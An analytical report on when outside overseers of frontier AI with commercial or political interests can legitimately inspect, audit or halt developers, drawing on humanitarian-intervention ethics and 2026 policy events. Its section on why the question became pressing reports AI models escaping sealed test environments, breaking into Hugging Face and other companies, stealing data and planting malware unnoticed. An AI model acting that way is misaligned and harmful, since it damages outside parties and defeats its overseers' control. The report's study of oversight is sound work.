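# When outside oversight of frontier AI is legitimate, given that the overseers have interests of their own

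## Who oversees AI development from outside, and what they stand to gain

Outside overseers inspect, judge or restrain the companies that build the most capable AI systems, without belonging to those companies. They include research non-profits, consulting firms, regulators and state prosecutors. Their oversight is meant to protect people from systems that can already break into computer networks, since a company racing to sell such systems is a poor judge of when they are too dangerous to run. But almost everyone able to do this work has interests of their own. An evaluator depends on the company for continued access. A government may buy the systems it regulates, or rely on them to stay ahead of a rival country, which in turn benefits from any delay. The question throughout this report is when a party with such interests can still legitimately oversee an AI developer, and with what powers.

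### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those not yet released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the best in general performance. It uses capability rather than computing power or spending because capability bears more directly on risk. The developer is the company or state project that builds such a system. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model, the developer is OpenAI, not the bank.

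An overseer is any party outside the developer that inspects, judges, restrains or stops its work. A company's own safety team does not count, however strict it is. Intervention is oversight that constrains the developer's choices, as when a regulator takes a model off the market. An evaluator that only runs a test is overseeing without intervening.

A party has mixed motives when it has both a protective aim and a commercial, political, strategic or institutional interest of its own. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), is a mild case. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the frontier ones, but it makes substantial use of free access to the companies' models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*,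 METR has disclosed that this access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Legitimacy is the right to exercise a power over others. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines it as a right to rule, where ruling means issuing rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who keep them. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that someone has that right. People can be wrong about this. For example, everyone may trust an auditing firm that hides fees that would end their trust if disclosed, and a town may despise a sound court.

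Legality is also different from legitimacy. A mayor who owns a bakery might lawfully appoint himself inspector of bakeries, but his right to do the job would still be doubtful. Buchanan and Keohane make the same point about international bodies. They reject the view that such a body is legitimate if states set it up by the recognised procedures of international law. Many of the consenting states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so it is hard to see how their consent could confer a right to rule. They also argue that an institution can have the right to rule without being fully just, in which case the proper response to its flaws is to reform it. This matters for AI because no overseer will be faultless, and requiring one would mean having no oversight.

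An overseer is independent if it isn't controlled by the party it oversees or by anyone else with a stake in the result. It is impartial if it applies the same standard to every party, whatever it stands to gain. A baker who inspects all the ovens in town, including his own, isn't independent, but he could in principle be impartial by judging them all against one checklist. An inspector with no bakery and no debts is independent but could still go easy on his friends.

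The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets a minimum standard for independence: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie its payment to what it finds. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with the condition about other business, since Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote the company's tools to large firms. Two months later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over failures in the way it tests its models. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had found. One lawsuit cannot show whether that complaint is justified, because a prosecutor has to start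 with one company. California's treatment of other developers with similar records would be better evidence of whether it is impartial.

### A ladder of intrusiveness

What an overseer may rightly do depends on how far the act reaches into the developer's affairs. From the mildest to the most severe, the steps are these:

1. Observing. The overseer studies what the developer publishes and how its public products behave. Anyone may do this, and most outside assessment today goes no further, according to Brundage and colleagues.
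2. Testing. The overseer runs its own trials on a system, often before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model called Astra and got four, NPR reports. The evaluators' own standard puts the time that is often necessary at 20 or more.
3. Auditing. The overseer checks the developer's claims and practices against things the public cannot see, such as code, training records and interviews with staff. In the European Commission's text of *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts for such work and request access to source code.
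4. Publishing findings. The overseer tells customers, investors, voters or regulators what it found, and the developer lives with the consequences.
5. Ordering changes. The overseer requires a fix, such as a stronger safeguard. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request mitigation measures where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.
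6. Halting work. The same article lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to stop a training run would reach further still.
7. Using force. Police seize a company's servers, or one state sabotages or bombs a data centre in another.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007) ranks state measures from least to most coercive on an "intervention ladder", where each step up needs a stronger justification. This rule carries over to AI for several reasons, the plainest being that more coercive measures do more harm when they are mistaken. A needless test wastes a week of engineers' time, but a needless halt may erase a company's lead over competitors who keep working, and a strike on a data centre can kill people and start a war.

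A developer can turn down an outside tester, so its agreement supplies much of the authority for a test. Hardly any company will agree to a forced shutdown, so the authority for one has to come from another source. Philosophers disagree about how much of this is a problem of legitimacy. *Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) describes one view, held by John Rawls, that legitimacy concerns first of all the justification of coercive power. On that view, the question of legitimacy applies fully to a forced shutdown but barely to a test the developer invited.

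A competitor with a role in oversight gains little from reading a rival's published safety report, but it could profit greatly from an order that stops the rival's next model for six months. The more severe a measure is, the more an overseer with such an interest gains from finding a pretext for it, and the more important it is that someone who doesn't stand to gain can check the reasons.

Under the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' framework, a measure should be proportionate to its intended effect and should rest on evidence or, where robust evidence is lacking, come with a programme to gather it. Evaluators of AI cannot yet reliably produce the evidence that the gravest measures call for. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to show that test results hold outside the settings of the test. This is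 a good argument for starting early with testing and auditing, since the evidence to justify a halt would have to come from them.

In *Snakes and ladders* (2016), the bioethicist Angus Dawson argues that the ladder is a poor model for thinking about policy and likely to produce bad decisions. Part of his objection applies to AI, because the order of the steps is only rough. A damning published report can hurt a company more than an order to repair a small fault, and an audit of the source code exposes secrets that a recall does not. The particular act therefore matters more than its place on the ladder.

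A ladder of interventions can also lead people to think that doing nothing is safe. Lord Krebs, who chaired the Nuffield working party, warned in his foreword that doing nothing is also a decision. In the 1930s about 2,000 people a year died in Britain of bovine tuberculosis, mostly from raw milk, and Parliament judged the risk too small to require pasteurisation. An overseer that could stop a dangerous training run but let it continue would also have made a choice.

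### What each overseer wants

| Overseer | Protective aim | Private interest | Which way the interest pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | Early warning of dangerous capabilities | Access to models, free computing, donations, influence | Mostly towards leniency, though worried donors may pull the other way |
| For-profit evaluators | Finding faults before the public suffers from them | Fees, repeat business, sales of other services | Towards leniency |
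| Insurers | Fewer and smaller accidents | Premiums, low payouts, freedom to exclude catastrophes | Towards strictness about the risks they cover, indifference to the rest |
| Rival companies | Avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone, their own industry included | Market share, trade secrets, time to catch up | Towards severity |
| The home government | Safety of its citizens and infrastructure | Military use, tax revenue, a national lead | Either way, often towards leniency |
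| A rival state | Safety of its own people from accidents or attacks that cross borders | Delay of a competitor, knowledge of its technology | Towards severity |
| An international body made up of states | Common rules and warnings across borders | The members' national interests; the body's own budget and remit | Wherever its strongest members lean |

Evaluators have reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." He attributed short testing windows and limited access to this voluntary arrangement. Evaluators' ties to companies can also be personal as well as financial. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies and that some people on one of its evaluations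 had close personal ties to company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because the people who know enough to judge the work have usually come into contact with those who do it.

Insurers could become overseers by making tests a condition of cover. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers currently exclude harm from AI because nobody can give them the data they need to price it. These exclusions protect only the insurers' own finances.

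The interests of rival companies and governments require more inference. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that leaders of several frontier companies called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its progress. They may all have been sincere, but each would also have gained if the others had slowed first. Concern about rivals even affects how companies treat evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally withholds the architecture of its models from the METR staff it has admitted, because they may also work for other companies. The American task force that follows up on the companies' safety promises has a second job. When President Trump announced it, he said that it would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*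 (2026).

Some proposals would place an international oversight body under the United Nations. Such a body would reflect the interests of its members. Buchanan and Keohane observe that international institutions need the consent of states for their major actions, which gives each powerful member a chance to bargain for its own interests.

The last column of the table matters most for designing oversight. An evaluator that depends on a company for access needs protection from the company, but the company needs protection when a competitor or a hostile state is involved in the oversight. A rule that helps with one of these problems may make the other worse. For instance, more freedom to publish strengthens a timid evaluator but also gives a rival a way to spread secrets.

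### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a sealed test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these break-ins only because the companies involved chose to disclose them. That fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, since Hugging Face's own security team had spotted suspicious activity, but no outside institution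 was responsible for detecting either company's break-ins. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release would not have helped with Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in the remedy it proposes. Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that the state's suit alleges more than 80 escapes from containment at OpenAI, a claim that was unproven at the time of filing.

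In September several companies responded by promising outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. By November both Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements, though Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) faults OpenAI's for how much control the company keeps. The federal government chose not to compel anyone. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The European Union has gone further in law, and the Commission's power to evaluate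 models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. But even the EU's act only recommends that large developers bring in third-party evaluators, and NPR found no law anywhere that requires it, so developers still mostly choose who examines them.

### What any arrangement must answer

Whoever the overseer is, five questions need an answer before it starts work.

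- Who authorised it? A contract with the developer, a national statute and a treaty confer different powers, and the party that granted them may be able to take them back.
- What may it do? The answer should say which acts are open to the overseer, against whom, for what purpose and until when.
- What keeps it fair? Somebody has to check that the overseer would reach the same verdict if it stood to gain from the opposite one.
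- What may it see? Too little access makes the verdict worthless, and too much can turn an inspection into a way of collecting trade secrets.
- Whom does it tell? A finding that only the developer reads protects the public only if the developer acts on it.

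## Whether an overseer's self-interest makes its oversight illegitimate

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether selfish motives make a humanitarian intervention illegitimate, and overseers of AI with mixed motives raise the same problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* defines such intervention as the use of military force by states or international organisations in response to atrocities such as genocide and ethnic cleansing. A state that sends troops into another country to stop a massacre usually wants something for itself as well, such as a weaker rival or an end to the flow of refugees.

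### Motive, intention and outcome

A motive is the further goal someone hopes to reach by acting, an intention is what they set out to do, and the outcome is what happens. *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, by the legal philosopher Fernando Tesón (2005), gives the example of someone who rescues a person in danger to appear as a hero in the local newspaper. The rescuer intended to save a life and did so. The vanity is a reason to think less of the rescuer, but the rescue was still good.

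Tesón takes the distinction from John Stuart Mill, who discussed the case of a man who saves another from drowning in order to torture him afterwards. The man's purpose changes the act itself, because the rescue is only the first step of something worse than letting the victim drown. In Tesón's own example, John frees Trevor from a slaveholder. John has rescued Trevor if he did it because he wants Trevor to repay a loan, but not if he did it to keep Trevor as his own slave.

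An AI company might report a security hole in a rival's model to win over the rival's customers. Its motive is commercial, but it intends to get the hole closed, which would make the public safer. If the company exaggerates the hole so that a regulator will keep the model off the market, it is no longer trying to get anything fixed.

The best-known rules for humanitarian intervention allow for mixed motives. In the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), twelve commissioners brought together by the Canadian government set six criteria for military action:

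- Right authority: a body entitled to approve the intervention has approved it, preferably the UN Security Council.
- Just cause: large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing is happening or about to happen.
- Right intention: the primary purpose is to halt or avert human suffering, whatever other motives the intervening states have.
- Last resort: there are reasonable grounds for believing that milder measures would fail.
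- Proportional means: the scale, duration and intensity of the force are the minimum that will protect the victims.
- Reasonable prospects: the action has a fair chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.

The commissioners thought that complete disinterestedness might be an ideal but would not always be a reality. They even saw a use for self-interest, because intervention costs money and puts soldiers at risk, and a government may need to point to some national benefit to win support for it at home. They ruled out selfish aims, such as redrawing borders. They looked for several states acting together, support from the victims and the backing of other countries in the region as signs of a proper aim.

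The weak point in this is the word "primary", because nobody can weigh a cabinet's pity for refugees against its wish to weaken an enemy, and the ministers themselves may not know which influenced them more. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007) argues for dropping the demand for disinterestedness altogether, on the cautious assumption that states are never wholly disinterested.

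Tesón also thinks it is a mistake to look for pure motives. Governments have a duty to their own citizens, so it would be wrong of them to care only about foreigners. A cynic can always find a selfish motive behind anything a government does, and no evidence could prove the cynic wrong. Tesón gives little weight to what leaders announce, since they may lie or misunderstand their own reasons. He thinks the best evidence of intention is what the intervener does, specifically whether its methods fit a rescue and whether it helps the country build free institutions afterwards. For AI, this means that a regulator's talk of public safety proves little, and that an evaluator who admits to a commercial interest is not disqualified by that alone.

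### Three wars of the 1970s

In March 1971 Pakistan's army began killing Bengalis in East Pakistan, where a party demanding autonomy had won the national election. About ten million people fled to India. India trained Bengali guerrillas, and full-scale war broke out in December after Pakistan bombed Indian airfields. The Pakistani forces in the east surrendered within two weeks, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. India had strong reasons of its own to fight. It couldn't support the refugees indefinitely, and the war split its main enemy in two.

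In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer counts India's 1971 intervention in East Pakistan as humanitarian, although India also had other motives. He had looked for interventions with purely humanitarian motives and found only cases with mixed ones. India's motives all favored the course of action that the Bengalis themselves wanted, and its troops left quickly without taking political control of the new state.

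The 2001 criteria fit this case less well. They exclude a war that aims from the outset to change borders, and India recognised Bangladesh while the fighting was still going on. India also had no authority from the Security Council, and the General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Anyone who thinks India was right to act must conclude that the criteria are too strict or that a good intervention can break some of them. Tesón accepts that a good intervention can break some of his own principles. He treats them as reasons for or against intervening, none of which settles the matter alone.

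Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, after repeated raids across its border by the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia under Pol Pot. The Khmer Rouge had caused the deaths of about 1.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, in less than four years. Vietnam took the capital within two weeks, put a friendly communist government in power and kept troops in the country until 1989.

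In *Saving Strangers* (2000), the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler still counts Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia as a humanitarian intervention. He holds that selfish motives disqualify an intervention only if they, or the means used, undermine a good humanitarian outcome. Vietnam's wish to control its neighbour did not keep it from ending the killing. Tesón has doubts, because Vietnam replaced one dictatorship with another. But the comparison with a rescuer who becomes the new slaveholder is strained here, because the new government, though harsh, did nothing on the scale of what the Khmer Rouge had done, and most Cambodians were far safer under it.

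Bellamy (2004), in *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention*, cites Vietnam's removal of the Khmer Rouge as an example used by those who put outcomes before motives. Bellamy himself treats the intervener's intention as central. One reason to resist judging an intervention by its outcome alone is that a good result may be an accident, and a state that did good by accident can't be trusted to do it again. Another is that outcomes keep changing.

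In October 1978 Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, whose forces had killed perhaps 300,000 Ugandans, seized a strip of northern Tanzania. The army of Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, drove the invaders out, then marched on Uganda's capital with Ugandan exiles and overthrew Amin in April 1979. Milton Obote, an old ally of Nyerere's whom Amin had deposed, returned to power after a disputed election in 1980. His army killed a very large number of civilians in the civil war that followed, so the outcome of the intervention looked much worse in 1985 than it had in 1979.

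An overseer has to decide before the outcome is known, so what can reasonably be expected matters more than what actually happens. In *Legitimacy and Humanitarian Intervention*, the political theorist James Pattison argues that legitimacy comes in degrees and depends mainly on how effective the intervener is likely to be. Self-interest then reduces legitimacy chiefly by making the intervener less effective. By this measure, Tanzania does better for removing Amin than for what came after, since Nyerere's friendship with Obote was well known.

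It is useful to treat the legitimacy of AI oversight as a matter of degree. An evaluator with a financial tie to a developer may have enough legitimacy to publish test results, which others can judge for themselves, but not enough to order a shutdown.

The governments that judged these wars had interests too. The United Nations kept seating the Khmer Rouge's delegates for years after Vietnam drove the regime from the capital, largely because China and the United States opposed Vietnam and its Soviet ally. Tanzania also overthrew a neighbour's government but escaped serious censure.

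### Pretexts, and parties with nothing to gain

If selfish motives are acceptable, a state that wants a war for selfish reasons can look for victims to rescue. The commissioners of 2001 knew this, and wrote that they did not mean "to license aggression with fine words". Two years later the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, mainly, they said, because of weapons that turned out not to exist. Tesón wrote his essay to defend that invasion as humanitarian. He argues that the coalition intended to free Iraqis from Saddam Hussein and did so, and that any security motives do not count against the invasion.

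Tesón answers several critics, including Walzer and Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission. Like Tesón, neither demands pure motives, but one important difference is how much harm an intervener has to show. The commission requires actual or imminent mass killing or ethnic cleansing, whereas Tesón accepts severe tyranny, even without continuing atrocities. A high threshold of harm stops more pretexts than an inquiry into the intervener's motives, provided that someone other than the intervener decides whether it has been met. By the same reasoning, a law that lets a regulator halt any AI model it considers risky leaves more room for pretexts than one that names the events that justify a halt, such as an escape from a sealed test environment.

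The standard reply to the pretext objection is that disinterested parties often do nothing. The great powers had little at stake in Rwanda in 1994 and let the genocide go on. India, Vietnam and Tanzania were suffering from crises in neighbouring countries, which gave them a reason to act that distant countries lacked.

Most evaluators of AI also have ties to the companies they examine, but the scarcity of disinterested parties is a weaker reason to accept self-interested ones in AI oversight than in war. A government can train disinterested inspectors and pay them out of taxes without asking anyone to die for strangers, so a shortage of them is partly the government's choice.

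### A test for interested overseers

In the wars, self-interest could do damage at three points: in the choice of where to intervene, in the conduct of the intervention and in the account of the facts. Vietnam's ten-year stay in Cambodia is the clearest example of an interest affecting conduct. As for the facts, the commissioners warned that parties to a crisis often spread competing versions of events to mislead outsiders. They would have liked a respected and impartial body to report on each case. The obvious candidate was the Red Cross, but it refused, because it has to stay out of political decisions to be able to work everywhere. This gives three questions for anyone who oversees AI with an interest of its own. Suppose again that a baker inspects the ovens in his town:

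1. Does the interest change which targets the overseer chooses? It does if the baker inspects only the bakeries that compete with his.
2. Does it change how the overseer behaves? It does if he closes a rival for a month over a fault that would earn a friend a warning.
3. Does it affect whether others can believe the findings? It does if he reports rat droppings that he swept up before anyone else could look.

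The standard for each decision is what a competent overseer with nothing to gain would have done. Being too lenient fails this standard as much as being too severe, so an evaluator that avoids testing its best customer's riskiest model fails in its choice of targets.

The consequences of a bad answer depend on the question. If the baker picks his targets unfairly, the cracked oven he finds still needs repair, but someone else should choose the targets. If he punishes unfairly, he can go on inspecting while someone else sets the penalties. Disbelief does the most harm to an overseer that can only report, because its reports are all it has to offer. An overseer that can halt a developer's work must choose its targets fairly, punish fairly and be believed.

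Having no conflict of interest doesn't give an overseer the right to act. A passer-by with no stake in the bread trade, for example, still has no right to search a bakery.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Most AI oversight uses no force. The commissioners would accept military intervention only in response to mass killing or the threat of it, because war itself kills people and can spread. Testing a model before release does not require such grounds. The commissioners also treated non-intervention as a way to protect peoples and cultures and let them settle their own differences, and a company has no comparable claim to be left alone. Self-interest is therefore easier to accept in a tester than in an invader. The comparison with war becomes closer as oversight becomes more coercive, and is closest when one state considers attacking another's data centres.

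AI oversight is also mostly preventive, whereas India could point to people who were already dying. The commission allows military action before a massacre, but only on clear evidence that large-scale killing is likely. If a regulator stops a model and no disaster follows, often nobody will know whether the model was dangerous or harmless. Wheeler's approach depends on outcomes, and in AI oversight these may not be enough to tell whether an honest overseer was right or whether a selfish one was using a pretext.

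The size of the risk is also disputed. By 1979 refugees had told reporters in detail what the Khmer Rouge were doing, but informed people still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. An overseer therefore has to rely partly on its own judgement, which its interests can distort even if it is honest. This weakens Tesón's separation between judging an act and judging the person who does it, which works when the facts are available to everyone. If the main reason to think a model is dangerous is that the overseer says so, the overseer's motives bear on whether to believe it. So of the three questions, the one about belief matters more for AI than it did for war.

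### Companies that call for a slowdown

A company that asks for rules to bind its whole industry is trying to influence whom overseers restrain and how, even though it isn't an overseer itself. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies slow down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. Besides admitting outside evaluators, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

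Critics quickly objected that the plan would protect Anthropic from competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf also objects that the government would be imposing Anthropic's existing testing practices on everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies, which can't afford to comply as easily as established ones. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that the vice president said the companies' pleas for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

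Parts of Amodei's essay support the suspicion. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express notes that he also wants waivers from antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies needn't wait for such a waiver to start work on common safety standards.

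The best answer to the charge that a company calls for regulation only to serve itself is that a sincere company would ask for binding rules too. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if every company believes a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first. A call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or cunning, and the details of the proposal and the company's behaviour are more informative.

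The proposal chooses its domestic targets fairly well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including compulsory audits and a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the rules would cover companies at or near the frontier, including Anthropic, so most start-ups would be exempt. But the rules would apply to a newcomer just as it became a serious competitor, so the American Conservative's complaint still partly holds. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, and wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness. A company acting in its own interest would more likely ask for a single lenient standard and protection from lawsuits.

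The proposal treats foreign targets differently. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). There may be good security reasons for the restrictions, but the restrictions also serve Anthropic's interest, so those reasons need support from people who would not profit.

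Anthropic's behaviour has changed since the first essay. In September, TechRadar fairly pointed out that none of the companies had named a model that the slowdown would delay. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It had also begun moving more than a hundred technical staff to safety and security work, Mynavi News reports. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

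Anthropic still does much less voluntarily than it wants the law to require. It is trying out a 14-day period during which researchers may not use a newly trained frontier model to make the next generation more capable, while Amodei wants a legal minimum of about 60 to 90 days. Fear of losing ground would explain the gap, and so would a preference for rules that slow rivals as much as Anthropic itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, criticized the wider industry in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), complaining that companies had called for governments to act together but had failed to show up in any meaningful way for the discussions at the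 UN.

The record is weakest on whether others can believe the company. Outsiders can't distinguish deliberate restraint from a schedule that slipped for ordinary technical reasons. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports Amodei's statement that the delay was a precaution and that no security incident caused it, but the public has only his word for this. Outsiders can partly check his account of the danger, because Hugging Face's own staff noticed the attack on their company. His worry that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months is a forecast, and people without a stake in the answer need to scrutinize it.

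None of this shows that the proposed rules are bad, since a selfish motive for suggesting a rule doesn't make it harmful. But it supports Karpf's narrower point that the industry should not shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. A legislature can take up Amodei's principles and leave the thresholds, exemptions and choice of inspectors to people who don't work for him. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would hold the power to switch it off. Le Pogam has his own interest in lighter rules, but he is right that the officials' motives matter, and the people who set the rules and choose the inspectors need watching too.

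Anthropic has said it will postpone training again in January if its safeguards aren't good enough. A second delay, while competitors keep releasing models, would be harder to attribute to self-interest than the first. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will need someone with access to Anthropic's systems to tell them whether the safeguards were ready.

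## Who can authorise outside oversight

Most overseers of AI now get their authority from the developer's consent. For example, any outsider who checks Anthropic's safeguards before training begins in January will do so because Anthropic allowed it. There are four other possible sources of authority: the law of the developer's home state, a treaty between states, a decision of the UN Security Council, and a claim of necessity by someone who acts without permission.

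| Source | Who grants the power | Who must obey | Who has no say | How the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's consent | The company's management | That company alone | Its rivals and everyone its systems could harm | The company cancels the agreement or lets it run out |
| Home-state law | The legislature | Every developer the law covers | People in other countries | Repeal, a court ruling, or expiry of an order or licence |
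| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Those states and, through their laws, their companies | States that stay out, and their people | A state withdraws after giving notice |
| Security Council decision | The Council's members | Every UN member state | Most states, which have no seat, and the developer | An end date or a new decision |
| Necessity | Nobody | Nobody | The target and any bystanders | The danger passes |

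### Two standards for judging authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that authority should serve the people under it. On his account, someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their orders than by deciding for yourself. These reasons include duties as well as wishes. A company already has reason not to release a model that would help terrorists make nerve gas, even if releasing it would be profitable. An overseer whose orders make the company more likely to withhold such a model therefore helps it do what it should have done anyway.

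Raz thought a government can have authority over some people and some questions but not others. A pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's view of which drugs are safe, because she knows more about drugs than the officials do. This complicates the case for AI oversight, since a developer's engineers usually understand their model better than any official. But Raz also thought that authorities help people coordinate, and expertise matters less for coordination. If every company would slow down provided the others did, a common rule lets them all do what each has reason to do, which even the best engineer can't achieve alone.

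Scott Hershovitz objects in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003) that Raz's test neglects the procedures by which governments make decisions. A wise general who seized power in a coup might pass it. Buchanan and Keohane's 2006 standard for global institutions pays more attention to how an institution gets and keeps its power. It has six parts:

- Consent of democratic states: democracies accept the institution and go on accepting it.
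- Minimal moral acceptability: it doesn't persistently violate basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it does its job about as well as any feasible alternative would.
- Integrity: its conduct roughly matches its declared goals and procedures.
- Transparency: outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, in a form they can understand.
- Accountability: someone can demand answers, impose penalties and dispute the terms on which others judge the institution.

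Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution has a stronger claim to rule the more of these conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. Their standard needs some adapting for a national law, where an elected legislature's vote can replace the consent of democratic states.

### The developer's consent

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed in September, rests only on the companies' consent. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord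 provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

Trump's signature therefore gave the government no new power over the companies, and each auditor gets its authority from the company that hires it. Raz distinguished advice, which people weigh along with other considerations, from an order, which is meant to replace their own judgement. The Accord's auditors can only advise, so by his standard they have hardly any authority.

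The Accord does better on comparative benefit, because no federal statute requires an auditor and an invited one is better than none. It is weaker on accountability, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The company can also end the arrangement, and it has most reason to do so when the auditor is about to find something damaging.

A company's consent is still a good basis for inspecting its systems and documents, since the company is free to share its own secrets. But the company can't accept a risk on behalf of other people. When a developer shortens an evaluator's biology test, the people who might be harmed by a danger the test misses haven't agreed to take that risk.

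A company can also consent to government oversight. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier systems, which the administration kept confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation asked Trump to publish it. They were right to ask. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what the government may inspect or what it has promised in return, so the framework fails the test of transparency whatever it contains.

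### The law of the home state

A statute can bind a developer that objects, as well as its competitors. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is only a bill, but it shows how Congress could delegate authority in stages. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license private verifiers, known as independent verification organisations. Every developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records and recommend repairs, but it couldn't stop anything itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

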